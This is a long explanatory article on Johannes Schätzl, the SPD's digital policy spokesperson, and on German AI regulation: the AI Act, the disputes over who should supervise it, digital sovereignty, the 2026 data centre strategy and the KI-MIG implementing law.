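# Johannes Schätzl on AI regulation in Germany

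## From election in 2021 to digital policy spokesperson in 2025

Johannes Schätzl (born 10 June 1993 in Hutthurm, north of Passau) is a German politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). He has sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2021 and is the digital policy spokesperson of the SPD's parliamentary group. He presents the group's position on digital policy in debates and to the press. Since May 2025 the SPD has governed as the smaller partner of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), so a government bill on artificial intelligence needs SPD votes, and Schätzl helps negotiate its terms with the CDU/CSU.

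Schätzl studied at the University of Passau and gives his profession as computer scientist in *Lists for individual Länder of parties*, the federal returning officer's register of candidates for the 2025 election. He won his seat in 2021 through the SPD's Bavarian list, on which he stood 17th, according to the candidate guide Wen Wählen?'s *Johannes Schätzl (SPD)*. German voters cast one vote for a constituency candidate and a second for a party's list in their state. Schätzl lost the Passau constituency with 20.9 per cent of first votes to 30.7 for Andreas Scheuer of the CSU, then federal minister for transport and digital infrastructure, according to the official result, *Bundestagswahl am 26. September 2021*.

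He has been a full member of the Bundestag's Digital Committee in both of his terms. He appears in the membership lists of the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) and, for the current term, its *Protokollauszug der 14. Sitzung* (2026). In 2022 he also joined the advisory board of the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms, energy, post and rail. The board consists of Bundestag members and state representatives. The agency has since become Germany's central AI supervisor, but in 2022 a digital politician would have joined its board because of its role in fixed-line and mobile networks.

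### Broadband and mobile networks

Networks were his main subject before 2025. The news site Netzpolitik lists the articles tagged with his name on an index page, *Schlagwort*. The older ones cover the minimum internet speed that every household is entitled to, a law to speed up network building that had stalled for a year over a dispute between two ministries, and a plan to cut federal broadband subsidies from 3 billion to 1 billion euros a year.

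He took his most concrete position on 13 May 2024. The Federal Network Agency had just published a draft decision that dropped the auction of mobile frequencies and instead required operators to cover 99.5 per cent of Germany's area by 1 January 2029. Zimmermann and Schätzl (2024), in *Neue Frequenzvergabe ist ein Meilenstein für bessere Mobilfunkversorgung*, welcomed this on behalf of the SPD group. Jens Zimmermann was then its digital policy spokesperson and Schätzl the deputy. They argued that the state had tried for years to close gaps piecemeal with subsidies, and that a coverage duty would make the market pay for the investment. They also backed a market solution for 1&1, the fourth and newest network operator.

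Their promise that dead spots would disappear within a few years went further than the draft, which left out half a per cent of Germany, about 1,800 square kilometres or twice the area of Berlin. Still, the press release shows a fairly clear preference for a binding duty on companies, with a numerical target and a deadline, over public money. One press release on mobile coverage is weak evidence of his general view of regulation, and other members of his group were responsible for AI at the time.

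### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament adopted it in March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is mainly a product safety law, like the rules for toys or electrical goods. Commission official Kilian Groß told the Digital Committee that the principle is that regulation should never go further than the risk.

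The top tier consists of uses that the Act bans outright. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people, or exploits their weaknesses, in ways likely to cause them serious harm. The Act also bans social scoring, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and, in most cases, emotion recognition at work and in schools. The police may not identify people in public spaces by their faces or other bodily features in real time, except for narrow purposes such as finding kidnapping victims or averting a terrorist threat.

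High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. Others are used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and justice, where a wrong decision can do a person lasting damage. The Act allows these systems on the market, but the provider must manage risks over the system's whole life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a human can oversee it and step in. Before it is sold, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets all these requirements. Most companies may carry out the assessment themselves. Robert Kilian, head of the testing company CertifAI, told the committee that this procedure worried companies most, since they had no experience with it and no established advisers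 to consult.

For a third level, the main duty is transparency, so a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into none of these levels and stays largely free of new duties. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for stronger rules on automated decisions, cited estimates that between 5 and 15 per cent of all AI systems would count as high-risk. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own rules.

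The original timetable was staggered. The bans applied after six months and the rules for general-purpose models after a year. Most of the rest was to follow after two years, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products after three. (In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties.)

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in Germany without being turned into German law, but Germany had to decide who would enforce it. The Commission's AI Office, which Groß expected to have about 100 staff, supervises the general-purpose models. The member states are mainly responsible for supervising AI systems, and each had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks whether products on the market follow the law and can penalise breaches. A notifying authority approves the bodies that carry out external conformity assessments, such as Germany's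 TÜV inspection companies.

Groß described the limited choices that remained for member states. A member state may set stricter rules for employers who use AI and decide, within limits, how far its police can use biometric identification. It may not add requirements for the product itself, because a system that is lawful in one member state must be allowed for sale in all of them.

### The SPD group's line

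The SPD group took its position on the supervisor early. Parliament and member states reached political agreement on the AI Act on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. On 10 December, in *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet*, Marvi and Zorn (2023) called for a single strong authority that would pool expertise. They wrote that Germany had to prevent a splintering of responsibilities "at all costs", and presented this as a lesson from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

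Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn signed the statement as the group's rapporteurs, the members who handle a particular law for their colleagues. Schätzl did not sign it, and it binds him only as any group position binds a member, so it would be wrong to quote it as his.

The two rapporteurs were content with the substance of the compromise. They were glad that the negotiators had not classed all generative AI as high-risk and that developers of the most powerful models would face binding rules instead of the voluntary commitment that had been under discussion. They regretted that a full ban on real-time biometric identification had failed. Two months later, as the member states prepared to vote, Marvi and Zorn (2024) published *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*, again as the only signatories. They called the choice of the national supervisor one of their most urgent subjects and wanted Germany to use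 its room for manoeuvre, for instance to protect employees.

### The hearing of 15 May 2024

Two days after the statement on mobile frequencies, the Digital Committee held a public hearing on how Germany should apply the AI Act. There was no bill yet. The committee, chaired by Tabea Rößner of the Greens, had invited eight experts as well as Groß. Marvi asked the SPD's questions in the first round and Zorn in the second. Schätzl was a member of the committee, but the Bundestag record contains no remarks by him.

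Marvi's opening question was more cautious than his December statement. He said that Germany's federal and sectoral structures for market surveillance had worked well, but that companies and consumers wanted a single point of contact. He asked which tasks should be central.

The argument for centralisation rested largely on bad experiences with data protection, which the sixteen states supervise separately in the private sector. Founders had told Kilian that the authorities in Berlin and Hamburg were much more demanding than those in Munich or Baden-Württemberg. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association asked what would happen if two or three authorities responsible for different aspects of the same product disagreed. Patrick Glauner, professor of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, recalled hearing in an earlier committee session that Germany already had 200 or 300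 market surveillance authorities, which gave her concern some weight.

Glauner, who also thought the AI Act unnecessary, nonetheless drew the opposite conclusion. AI is used in farm machines, cars and medical devices, and he thought no single authority could know all these fields. Several experts who favoured a central authority conceded part of this argument. Kilian pointed out that the financial supervisor, BaFin, already had rules requiring banks to test the models they use to estimate credit risk, so moving that work elsewhere would waste existing knowledge. Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, made the same case for medical devices. She would have centralised complaints, general coordination and contact with Brussels, and left the specialist supervisors in place. Most of the experts could therefore not recommend anything as simple as "one strong authority".

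David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, raised the most awkward objection, which was constitutional. He explained that the federation could either set up its own central authority or leave supervision to the states, but a federal AI office could not work jointly with state authorities because the constitution forbids such mixed administration. This counted against the proposal Kilian had just made for a federal authority with a task force to make sure state supervisors interpreted the law uniformly. Roth-Isigkeit saw hardly any alternative to centralisation. He would have kept the states out of market surveillance as far as possible, perhaps leaving them to advise companies and run the regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test AI systems under supervision.

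Roth-Isigkeit mentioned that a colleague, Professor Martini, thought a treaty between the federation and the states was necessary. They disagreed about whether a federal AI supervisor would inevitably end up supervising the states' own offices when they use AI. Roth-Isigkeit thought it would not, since the Act is aimed mainly at the companies that provide the systems.

Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the Free Democrats (FDP) listed four federal authorities under discussion: the cartel office, the office for information security, the data protection commissioner and the Federal Network Agency. Büttner-Thiel declined to choose, and Kilian suggested the Federal Network Agency as an example. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv thought it a logical candidate because it already coordinated other authorities under the Digital Services Act, but she expected the data protection authorities to be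 involved in most cases anyway. Fetic thought either the Federal Network Agency or the data protection authorities could work. The Federal Network Agency was the more conventional market surveillance authority but would need people who understood fundamental rights. The data protection authorities had that knowledge but might lack experience in testing products. A new authority would take too long to build. Overall, opinion at the hearing leaned towards the Federal Network Agency, without great enthusiasm and partly because time was short.

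In the SPD's second round, Zorn asked Oliver Suchy of the trade union confederation DGB how the law could strengthen employees' say when companies introduce AI. Suchy wanted a compulsory assessment of the effects on a workplace before an AI system is introduced, because works councils were too often involved only after management had decided. From the start, the SPD was concerned with protection at work as well as with who would be responsible for supervision.

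### The end of the coalition

On 6 November 2024, six months after Rößner told the hearing that Germany was early and in good time, Chancellor Olaf Scholz (SPD) dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner (FDP). The coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP broke apart, and the government lost its majority. Germany held a new election on 23 February 2025. In his *Newsletter Nr. 11 November 2024* (2024), the Bavarian SPD member Andreas Mehltretter doubted that the election could have come sooner, since many parties had not yet nominated their candidates.

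Zimmermann lost his Odenwald constituency in the February 2025 election and left the Bundestag, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jens Zimmermann (politician)*. Schätzl also lost in Passau, but this time he was third on the Bavarian list. The official count in Landkreis Passau's *Bekanntmachung des endgültigen Wahlergebnisses zur Bundestagswahl am 23. Februar 2025* (2025) gives him 20,121 first votes, or 14 per cent, against 58,538 for the CSU's candidate. He succeeded Zimmermann as spokesperson during 2025. Table.Media's *SPD warns of legal limitations to Dobrindt's cyber defense plans* (29 October 2025) gives him that title and reports his caution about the interior minister's plans for cyber defence.

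Germany missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming an AI supervisor. The old government had not sent the Bundestag a bill to name one, and the new parliament had little more than five months between the election and the deadline. The collapse of the coalition surely contributed to the delay, although it does not explain why the government sent no bill in the half-year between the hearing and Lindner's dismissal. The Bundestag did not take up the implementing law until 2026.

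## The digital ministry, digital sovereignty and data centres, 2025 to 2026

The new coalition reorganised the government's own digital work before it dealt with AI supervision. In their coalition agreement, the CDU/CSU and the SPD promised a ministry for digitalisation and state modernisation under a CDU minister, but left its powers open. dpa-AFX (2025) reported on 18 April that the parties were still negotiating over its tasks, size and location.

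The old division of digital policy among ministries was hard to defend. The interior ministry was responsible for online public services and cybersecurity, and the transport ministry for networks and data policy. The research and economics ministries both worked on AI. Germany had planned to put all its administrative services online by the end of 2022 and had still not done so.

Schätzl, then still deputy spokesperson, told the news agency that the ministry would give digital interests a strong voice in the cabinet. He wanted it to combine digital infrastructure with digital administration and to strengthen Germany's competitiveness. The industry association Bitkom wanted the ministry to have more responsibilities, including the regulation and promotion of AI. Schätzl's remarks quoted by dpa-AFX do not mention AI, which is unsurprising because he had worked mainly on networks.

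Chancellor Friedrich Merz settled the ministry's powers by decree in May. Bitkom (2025) was pleased that it would have its own budget and take over many policy areas from other ministries, among them digital infrastructure. The new minister, Karsten Wildberger, came from business. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, Wildberger (2026) recalled starting with seven people and an empty office. A year later he had 550 staff from six ministries.

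In a budget speech that the federal government published, Wildberger listed what his ministry finances from the special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which is outside the regular budget. The list includes network expansion, the government's own IT, the modernisation of official registers, and a European digital wallet that citizens can use to prove their identity. So Schätzl got the combination he had asked for. But the interior minister kept responsibility for cyber defence, and the economics minister kept energy, which mattered when the government turned to data centres.

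Besides the digital ministry, the coalition agreement included, according to Bitkom, a duty to offer at least one digital means of payment alongside cash, the continuation of the electronic patient record, and a student ID. Bitkom regretted that the agreement did not mention what AI could do for health care or provide money for the next round of the programme that equips schools.

Schätzl's main theme on public administration was less paperwork. On 5 November 2025 the cabinet adopted a package to cut bureaucracy, and he welcomed it in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bürger:innen und Unternehmen werden von überflüssiger Bürokratie entlastet* (2025). He said people had to notice the improvement in daily life, and gave the example of a digital child benefit application with immediate payment. He did not mention AI there, and he did not discuss its use by public authorities in the two Bundestag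 speeches described below.

His working group returned to the subject in July 2026 with the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Ein bundesweites digitales Bürgerkonto* (2026), which proposes one national online account for all state services. It gives the example of someone who moves house and may then have to re-register a car, apply for a parking permit, update an identity card and register for dog tax, usually through separate procedures. The paper sets out the group's position and is not a personal statement by its spokesperson.

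In *KI-Torschlusspanik*, Menhard (2026) reported from the government's digital summit in November 2026 that the public sector, especially public administration, was a particularly attractive market for AI.

### The budget speech of September 2025

The Bundestag debated the ministry's first budget on 16 September 2025, when the ministry was 133 days old. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025), the verbatim record, shows a dispute about the budget's size. The ministry's own budget was only about 11 million euros, because most of its money was in the special fund. Robin Jünger of the AfD called this symbolic politics and a shadow budget. His colleague Tobias Ebenberger then listed some of the sums in the fund, including 243 million euros for the citizen account and 331 million for digital identity and the wallet.

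Schätzl stayed out of this argument and spent his whole speech on digital sovereignty, which he called the digital policy issue of the time. He defined it as the ability to shape and protect "our own data" with one's own technologies and infrastructure, according to one's own rules, values and interests. Many people use the term to mean having a choice between suppliers, but his definition is more demanding because it requires the technology itself to be one's own. He did not make clear whether "own" meant German or European, though his first example was European.

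His argument was political. Whoever controls data, runs platforms or determines networks has power over others, he said, so a country without digital sovereignty will sooner or later become politically dependent. He therefore called it a foundation of democracy. He then named four sums to show that the budget followed this principle:

- 174 million euros for a European cloud, through a scheme that lets EU states subsidise important joint projects
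- 40 million euros for openDesk and openCode, two projects of the government's Centre for Digital Sovereignty (ZenDiS). openDesk is an office suite for public authorities, and openCode is a platform on which they share software.
- 170 million euros for the digital radio of the police, fire brigades and rescue services
- 3 billion euros for fibre-optic networks in rural areas

Only two items on the list, the cloud project and the ZenDiS money, directly create alternatives to foreign suppliers. Together they come to 214 million euros, about 6 per cent of the total, which makes the list weaker as a programme for independence than it first appears. Fibre accounts for almost nine-tenths. Schätzl justified it by saying that sovereignty also means equal opportunities, and it fits his long interest in broadband, but a village with a fast connection can use an American cloud service as easily as a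 European one.

Schätzl thanked Wildberger for repeatedly putting digital sovereignty first, and also thanked the finance minister and the budget committee, as one would expect from a coalition politician speaking for his own government's budget. He asked nothing specific of Wildberger. Shortly before him, Thomas Pauls of the CDU/CSU had told the Bundestag, as a sign of success, that all the big American providers wanted to build data centres in Germany. By Schätzl's definition of digital sovereignty, that is at best a mixed success, but he did not respond to Pauls's claim.

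### Open source and the cost of independence

Schätzl came closest to criticising suppliers in the press statement of November 2025, where he said that a modern state must not become dependent on international technology companies because losing control would create new obstacles to innovation. He named no company there, and in the two Bundestag speeches he did not name a foreign cloud or AI supplier as a cause for concern. It is therefore unclear from these texts whether he worries more about office software, cloud storage or AI models. The texts also contain no rule for public purchasing, such as a preference for open source in tenders, and the nearest thing to one is the money for openDesk.

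Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. The Sovereign Tech Agency supports such software with federal money. In the agency's statement for a Bundestag hearing in December 2024, Groh (2024) wrote that open source appeals to governments because they can inspect the code and adapt it to their needs without relying on one supplier. Groh conceded that integrating and maintaining it takes technical skill and resources.

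In its statement for the same hearing, BITMi, an association of medium-sized German IT companies, argued that proprietary software, whose code belongs to the maker, often comes with high reliability, contractually guaranteed maintenance and full support. It wanted the state to use both proprietary and open-source software. BITMi was defending its own trade, but the complication it raised is real. A much smaller part of the German software industry works with open source, so a strict preference for it would hurt German companies as well as Microsoft.

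In his budget speech, Schätzl indirectly answered the objection that European alternatives are more expensive or weaker. If dependence on foreign technology leads to political dependence, a higher price may be worth paying. But he did not say how much more an authority should pay or how much loss of quality it should accept. The 40 million euros are a subsidy for building the alternatives, not an estimate of what it would cost to switch the administration to them.

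### The data centre strategy

In spring 2026 the government presented the first national data centre strategy, which the Bundestag debated on 16 April as paper 21/4910. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026), Wildberger told members that Germany had more than 2,000 data centres with a combined capacity of about 3 gigawatts, the most in Europe. (The industry measures capacity by the electrical power a site can draw.) The centres used 20 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 4 per cent of German consumption.

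By 2030 the government wants to at least double total capacity, to more than 6 gigawatts, and to quadruple the computing power available for AI. It plans 28 measures, which Wildberger grouped under energy, land and technology.

Power is the main bottleneck for data centres. Operators apply for a grid connection long before they build, and some apply with no real intention of building, which delays the others. The government wants to move these speculative applications to the back of the queue. Carolin Wagner of the SPD said that operators would have to buy all their electricity from renewable sources by 2027.

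The coalition is looking to old industrial sites as locations for data centres. Marvin Schulz of the CDU/CSU said that these sites often already have a power supply, while a company that finds a new plot may wait years for a development plan, environmental assessments and the local council's decision. The government also wants to give municipalities that host data centres a share of the trade tax, to make the centres more popular locally.

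Waste heat was the most disputed part. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which can warm homes if a heating network is near enough. In Eschborn, near Frankfurt, a data centre is to heat the public swimming pool, which has until now been the town's largest gas consumer. Wildberger wanted to make the rules on using waste heat more "pragmatic", especially for sites far from any settlement.

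### Schätzl in the debate of 16 April 2026

Schätzl spoke third, after the minister and Jünger. He welcomed the strategy at the beginning and end of his speech, but his argument in between was more sceptical.

He started with Amazon, which he said had a million robots in its warehouses. In the most modern ones AI directs the robots, and parcels leave up to 25 per cent faster. For Schätzl this was no longer ordinary automation but a new kind of industry based on data, and computing power was its foundation. (Amazon is also one of the largest American cloud providers. In this speech it appears only as an example to learn from.)

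He then compared Germany's 3 gigawatts with more than 40 in China and more than 50 in the United States. In the six months that Germans spend discussing a strategy, he said, the Americans add more capacity than Germany has. If his figures are right, the whole expansion the government plans up to 2030 equals less than six months of American construction, though he did not say so explicitly. Even if Germany met the target, it would have about an eighth of the capacity the United States has today.

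Schätzl concluded that Germany could not win on volume alone and needed to choose where to use AI. He saw Europe's advantage in mechanical engineering, cars and chemicals, where companies hold industrial data that AI needs. He had opened his speech by praising the government for outlining fields of application, but now said that Germany still had to define its own. This was his only real criticism of the strategy, and he put it very politely. Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens, who spoke next, applauded when he called for a clear strategic answer.

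Schätzl demanded competitive electricity prices as a condition of industrial policy, not as a gift to companies. Ruben Rupp of the AfD called out to ask whether the SPD group knew about this. Schätzl did not explain how he would lower prices or who would pay.

He also said that new AI models can automatically find security weaknesses in almost any technical system, and that this creates an enormous imbalance of power if only a few actors have this ability. He did not name a model or company. His idea of sovereignty, which in 2025 had covered control of data, platforms and networks, now also included control of the most capable AI.

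He ended with his largest demand, saying that Europe would need a three-digit number of billions of euros, from public and private sources, to compete adequately. Even 100 billion would be several hundred times the cloud and open source money he had praised seven months earlier. He did not say how much should be public or what Germany should contribute. He also did not mention AI gigafactories, the very large computing sites for training AI models that the EU plans to co-fund, although they would be an obvious use for such money.

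Wildberger had opened the debate and did not speak again after Schätzl, so there was no reply.

### What the critics said

Lenhard's criticism was the most damaging because it concerned the central number. She had asked the government in writing how it arrived at a fourfold increase in AI capacity, and learned that it had not analysed demand. She compared this to a doctor who prescribes four times the dose before examining the patient. Training a large model, running a finished one for many users and scientific computing need different facilities in different places, so a country that does not distinguish between them may build the wrong ones. She made the same complaint about sovereignty, as the government could not list for her which parts of the supply chain were in European hands.

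Wagner, speaking for the SPD after Schätzl, also wanted the government to define precisely what the capacity was for. So the Greens and the SPD were closer on this point than their overall verdicts suggest. Wagner was blunter than Schätzl in other respects too. She warned against data centres that serve somebody's business model but create no jobs, and did not want a few large, mainly American companies to take the profits. She also told Wildberger to speak to the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, because she thought Reiche's plans for solar and offshore wind power would undermine the strategy.

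The Greens and the Left accused the government of contradicting itself on sustainability. Reiche's ministry was preparing an amendment to the energy efficiency law that would loosen the requirements for data centres. Anna Lührmann of the Greens said that new centres would have to prove their efficiency only on paper and no longer in operation. She cited the campaign group LobbyControl, which had found wording proposed by Microsoft in the draft. When Sonja Lemke of the Left asked Wildberger about the contradiction, he answered that Germany already had the most energy-efficient data centres in the world. His answer did not explain why the government wanted to relax the rules.

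Lührmann accepted that Germany needs more data centres, and wanted the government to bring operators together with towns and factories that could use the heat. Lemke rejected the strategy altogether. Her best argument was that data centres compete with other businesses for electricity. She said that Frankfurt and parts of Berlin had no grid connections left for either, and that the investors behind data centres could push everyone else aside. Daniel Bettermann of the SPD partly confirmed this, saying that expansion around Frankfurt, which has more than a third of German data centre capacity, was reaching its limits.

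Lemke overreached when she said that no use of AI was currently profitable, which is hard to reconcile with Schätzl's example of Amazon's warehouses. When Wagner asked her about cancer diagnosis, she conceded that some applications were useful, and Schätzl called out "Ah!" Lemke replied that medical systems which classify images need far less energy than language models, for which companies were building the largest data centres. This distinction was fair, and it is another reason to do the analysis of demand that Lenhard had requested.

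### American investment in autumn 2026

More data centres do not automatically make a country more independent. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU pointed out in the April debate that about 70 per cent of data centre investment goes into hardware, which operators often have to replace after two to four years. To show how far behind Germany was, Schulz compared a new Bavarian data centre with 10,000 chips to one in Texas with 500,000. The American company Nvidia is building both, the Bavarian one together with Deutsche Telekom.

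The tension became more obvious in October, when American technology companies announced investments worth billions at a government summit for investors. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (2026) treats the event as proof that the government had largely given up its ambitions for digital sovereignty. Published nine days later, the digital rights group's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026) attacks the reasoning behind the policy, which it describes as a belief that enough American data centres in Germany would tie the two countries so closely together that nothing could happen to Germany. The article also criticises plans for the German intelligence services to use Google's cloud software for secret information.

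This is an opponent's summary, and the government would presumably describe things differently. In *Ergebnisse des letzten Digitalgipfels*, Bergt (2026) reported that others also criticised how the government had kept its promise of the previous year to become less technologically dependent on the United States.

There is a reasonable case for the investments, because they bring capacity that Germany lacks and Schätzl considers essential. But an American provider remains subject to American law wherever its servers are, and US authorities can require it to hand over data stored abroad. Schätzl's 2025 definition called for Germany's own infrastructure under its own rules, so an Amazon data centre in Germany would not meet it, even though the centre would count towards the 6 gigawatts.

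## The German law implementing the AI Act, February to July 2026

The federal cabinet adopted the implementing law on 11 February 2026, half a year after the EU's deadline for naming a supervisor. Its short title, KI-MIG, stands for market surveillance and the promotion of innovation in AI. The law names the German authorities that enforce the AI Act, sets out their tasks and powers, and lets them fine companies that do not cooperate. On the day of the decision, Ralf Wintergerst, president of the industry association Bitkom, said in its *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) that the law would determine whether the AI Act became a project for innovation or for bureaucracy.

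### Who supervises what

The Federal Network Agency becomes the central market surveillance authority and is responsible wherever no specialised supervisor exists. Sectors that already have a supervisor keep it. *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), which the AI industry association KI Bundesverband wrote for its members, gives the financial supervisor BaFin as an example. Authorities that already check machines or medical devices also check the AI inside them. In education, social services and some other areas, sixteen state authorities remain responsible.

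The agency also gets several new units and tasks:

- A coordination and competence centre brings together AI experts who help other authorities with difficult cases. It is also meant to make sure that all of them interpret the Act in the same way.
- The independent market surveillance chamber (UKIM) supervises AI in areas that are sensitive for fundamental rights, such as biometrics, policing, justice and elections.
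- A central office takes complaints from the public.
- At least one regulatory sandbox gives special access to small firms, start-ups and researchers.

Companies can also test a high-risk system in real conditions outside the sandbox, for example with customers before launch. They submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, and if it does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. The AI Act allows this where national law provides for it. The rule protects companies from delays, but an understaffed authority could end up approving plans without reading them. Participants must normally give informed consent. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once for the same period.

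### Example: a bank's credit-scoring system

If a bank uses AI to estimate whether a customer will repay a loan, the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. Lending is a regulated financial activity and BaFin supervises the bank, so BaFin also supervises the system. If the bank wants to test the system on real applicants first, it must send BaFin its plan, which starts the 30-day period.

If a bank rejects a customer's application, the customer can ask it to explain what part the AI played. The market surveillance authorities are also responsible for enforcing this right, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the Digital Committee's report on the bill. A customer who doesn't know that BaFin is responsible can complain to the central office at the Federal Network Agency, which forwards the complaint. BaFin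 can ask the coordination centre for help if the technology is too complicated for its staff.

A small change in the facts can lead to a different supervisor:

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A bank's credit scoring | BaFin |
| A loan broker's system for assessing customers | Federal Network Agency |
| The bank's software for sorting job applications | Federal Network Agency |
| Image analysis for cancer diagnosis | The authority for medical devices, usually a state office |
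| Software that grades pupils at a state school | An authority of that state |
| Facial recognition used by the Federal Police | Independent market surveillance chamber |

The Federal Network Agency supervises a bank's hiring software because BaFin is responsible only for AI directly connected with financial business. One bank can therefore have two AI supervisors, in addition to the data protection authority.

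### Schätzl's speech of 20 March 2026

The Bundestag first debated the bill on 20 March. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 66. Sitzung* (2026), Wildberger opened the debate by promising clear structures without expensive extras. He said companies would keep the contacts they knew and the government had deliberately chosen not to create a new "super-authority" for AI. He also said that further centralisation might look obvious but had to be compatible with the constitution.

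Carolin Wagner, the SPD's first speaker, noted that the cabinet had divided responsibility for high-risk systems more finely than the ministry's original draft had. She did not openly object, but the change took the bill further from the single strong authority her group had demanded in 2023.

Schätzl, the eighth speaker, asked members to imagine an AI system that helps diagnose cancer. It analyses medical images and gives an assessment that influences the choice of therapy. He said such a system can save lives but also intervenes deeply in them, which was why Europe had to set the standards and had created the AI Act.

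Schätzl's diagnostic system was a good example of a high-risk system. It was an even better example of the problem with the bill, though he did not mention that problem and may not have meant to illustrate it. The German states supervise most medical devices, so the Federal Network Agency would not normally be responsible for such a system. Hospitals in Bavaria and Hamburg with doubts about the same product could therefore have to deal with different offices.

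He said that AI can discriminate, can be opaque, and currently concentrates a great deal of power in the hands of a few people, and he asked the Bundestag to take those who worry about these risks seriously. The new supervisors can address discrimination and opacity by enforcing the Act's rules on training data and documentation. They can do much less about concentrated power, because market surveillance examines products one at a time and a system that meets every requirement can still make its owner more powerful.

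Schätzl then placed Europe between simplified models of the United States, where only the market dominates, and China, where only the state does. He said Europe's strength would be to combine innovation with protection, and predicted that technologies people really trust would prevail, giving Europe a competitive advantage. Wildberger, the minister, had made nearly the same argument, calling safety Germany's moat. But he had also described a founder from Munich whose first customer was an American company, because the legal framework in the United States was quicker and easier to apply. Schätzl offered no evidence for his prediction, though one anecdote does not refute it.

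Schätzl was polite but fairly critical about the bill. He called the questions it answers "banal", since they concern who checks compliance and how the rules are enforced, but a little later he said that national implementation would decide whether innovation succeeded. He found it understandable that the bill combined several authorities with the Federal Network Agency as coordinator, but said the Bundestag would have to examine whether it could define responsibilities more clearly, bundle procedures and avoid duplicate structures. He said it mattered only whether supervision worked in practice, not who was formally responsible.

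Schätzl did not say which responsibilities he found unclear or which structures he considered duplicates. He also did not mention the independent chamber, although it was the most contested part of the bill. His three tests therefore left the coalition a lot of room to negotiate.

### The hearing and the committee's changes

The Digital Committee heard ten experts on 23 March, three days after the debate. Lajla Fetic, Patrick Glauner and Robert Kilian had already taken part in the May 2024 hearing. Three others headed federal authorities that had been discussed then as possible AI supervisors: Klaus Müller of the Federal Network Agency, Claudia Plattner of the office for information security, and the data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider. The consumer federation vzbv, AlgorithmWatch, Bitkom and a research institute for public administration also sent experts. The committee's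 report lists the experts' names and refers to the video recording for their statements.

On 10 June the committee adopted amendments from the CDU/CSU and SPD. Wagner was the SPD's rapporteur for the bill, so Schätzl cannot simply be credited with them, even if he helped negotiate as the group's spokesperson. They can still be compared with what Schätzl had asked for in March.

The committee clarified some responsibilities but reassigned few. It specified that the Federal Network Agency supervises AI used by insurance, investment and loan brokers. The agency must also publish the contact details of all the authorities on its website, and the Bundestag report suggests adding a chart showing who is responsible for what. This is useful for companies because the division of responsibilities is complicated.

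The states can now choose to name a single contact for the coordination centre and the complaints office. A new federal-state committee on AI is to discuss actual cases so that authorities assess similar systems the same way. The SPD said this was a response to problems found in a trial run of the law with authorities and companies. The coordination centre may now offer training and recommendations for inspections on its own initiative.

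The amendments did least to reduce duplicate structures. They abolished no authority and added another coordinating body. The law does not create a "one-stop shop", a single office for companies to deal with. In a resolution passed with the law, the coalition described this as a goal to keep pursuing within the federal system.

The law did more to meet Schätzl's demand that supervision should work in practice. Within 18 months of the law's entry into force, the government must evaluate how the supervisory authorities carry out their tasks and cooperate. Within three years, it must also evaluate whether the supervisory structure is effective, friendly to innovation and low in bureaucracy. For this second evaluation, it must consider the views of companies, consumer groups, trade unions and civil society, and ask the authorities whether they have enough staff and money. The Bundestag receives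 both reports.

The first evaluation is due in January 2028 at the earliest, because the law could not enter into force before the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, had dealt with it in July 2026. The EU has meanwhile postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and later. A report written in early 2028 can therefore describe how the authorities work together, but it will contain very little about the enforcement of the Act's most important rules. The three-year deadline falls after the next regular federal election, so a different Bundestag will probably have to draw the conclusions.

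Another amendment creates a register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic. The AI Act requires this register, which is not public. Public bodies of the states do not have to register their systems.

### Is the chamber independent enough?

The legal dispute is over who should supervise AI used by the police, border authorities and courts. An expert quoted by the Science Media Center argued that Article 74 of the AI Act assigns these sensitive areas to the data protection authorities. Germany instead gives them to a chamber at the Federal Network Agency, which the expert thinks may breach EU law. heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reports that the data protection authorities had themselves asked for this role.

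A good reply to this form of the argument is that Article 74 also lets a member state choose another authority, provided that it meets the same conditions of independence as a data protection authority. The chosen authority's members may not take instructions from anyone, and it needs its own staff and budget. Germany was therefore free to create a chamber, and the question is whether the chamber meets these conditions.

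In the committee, the Left objected that the same people would head the chamber and the Federal Network Agency, and said that this probably did not satisfy the Act. The people who lead an ordinary federal agency would also have to be fully independent when they supervise the police. This is a stronger objection than the claim that only data protection authorities are allowed.

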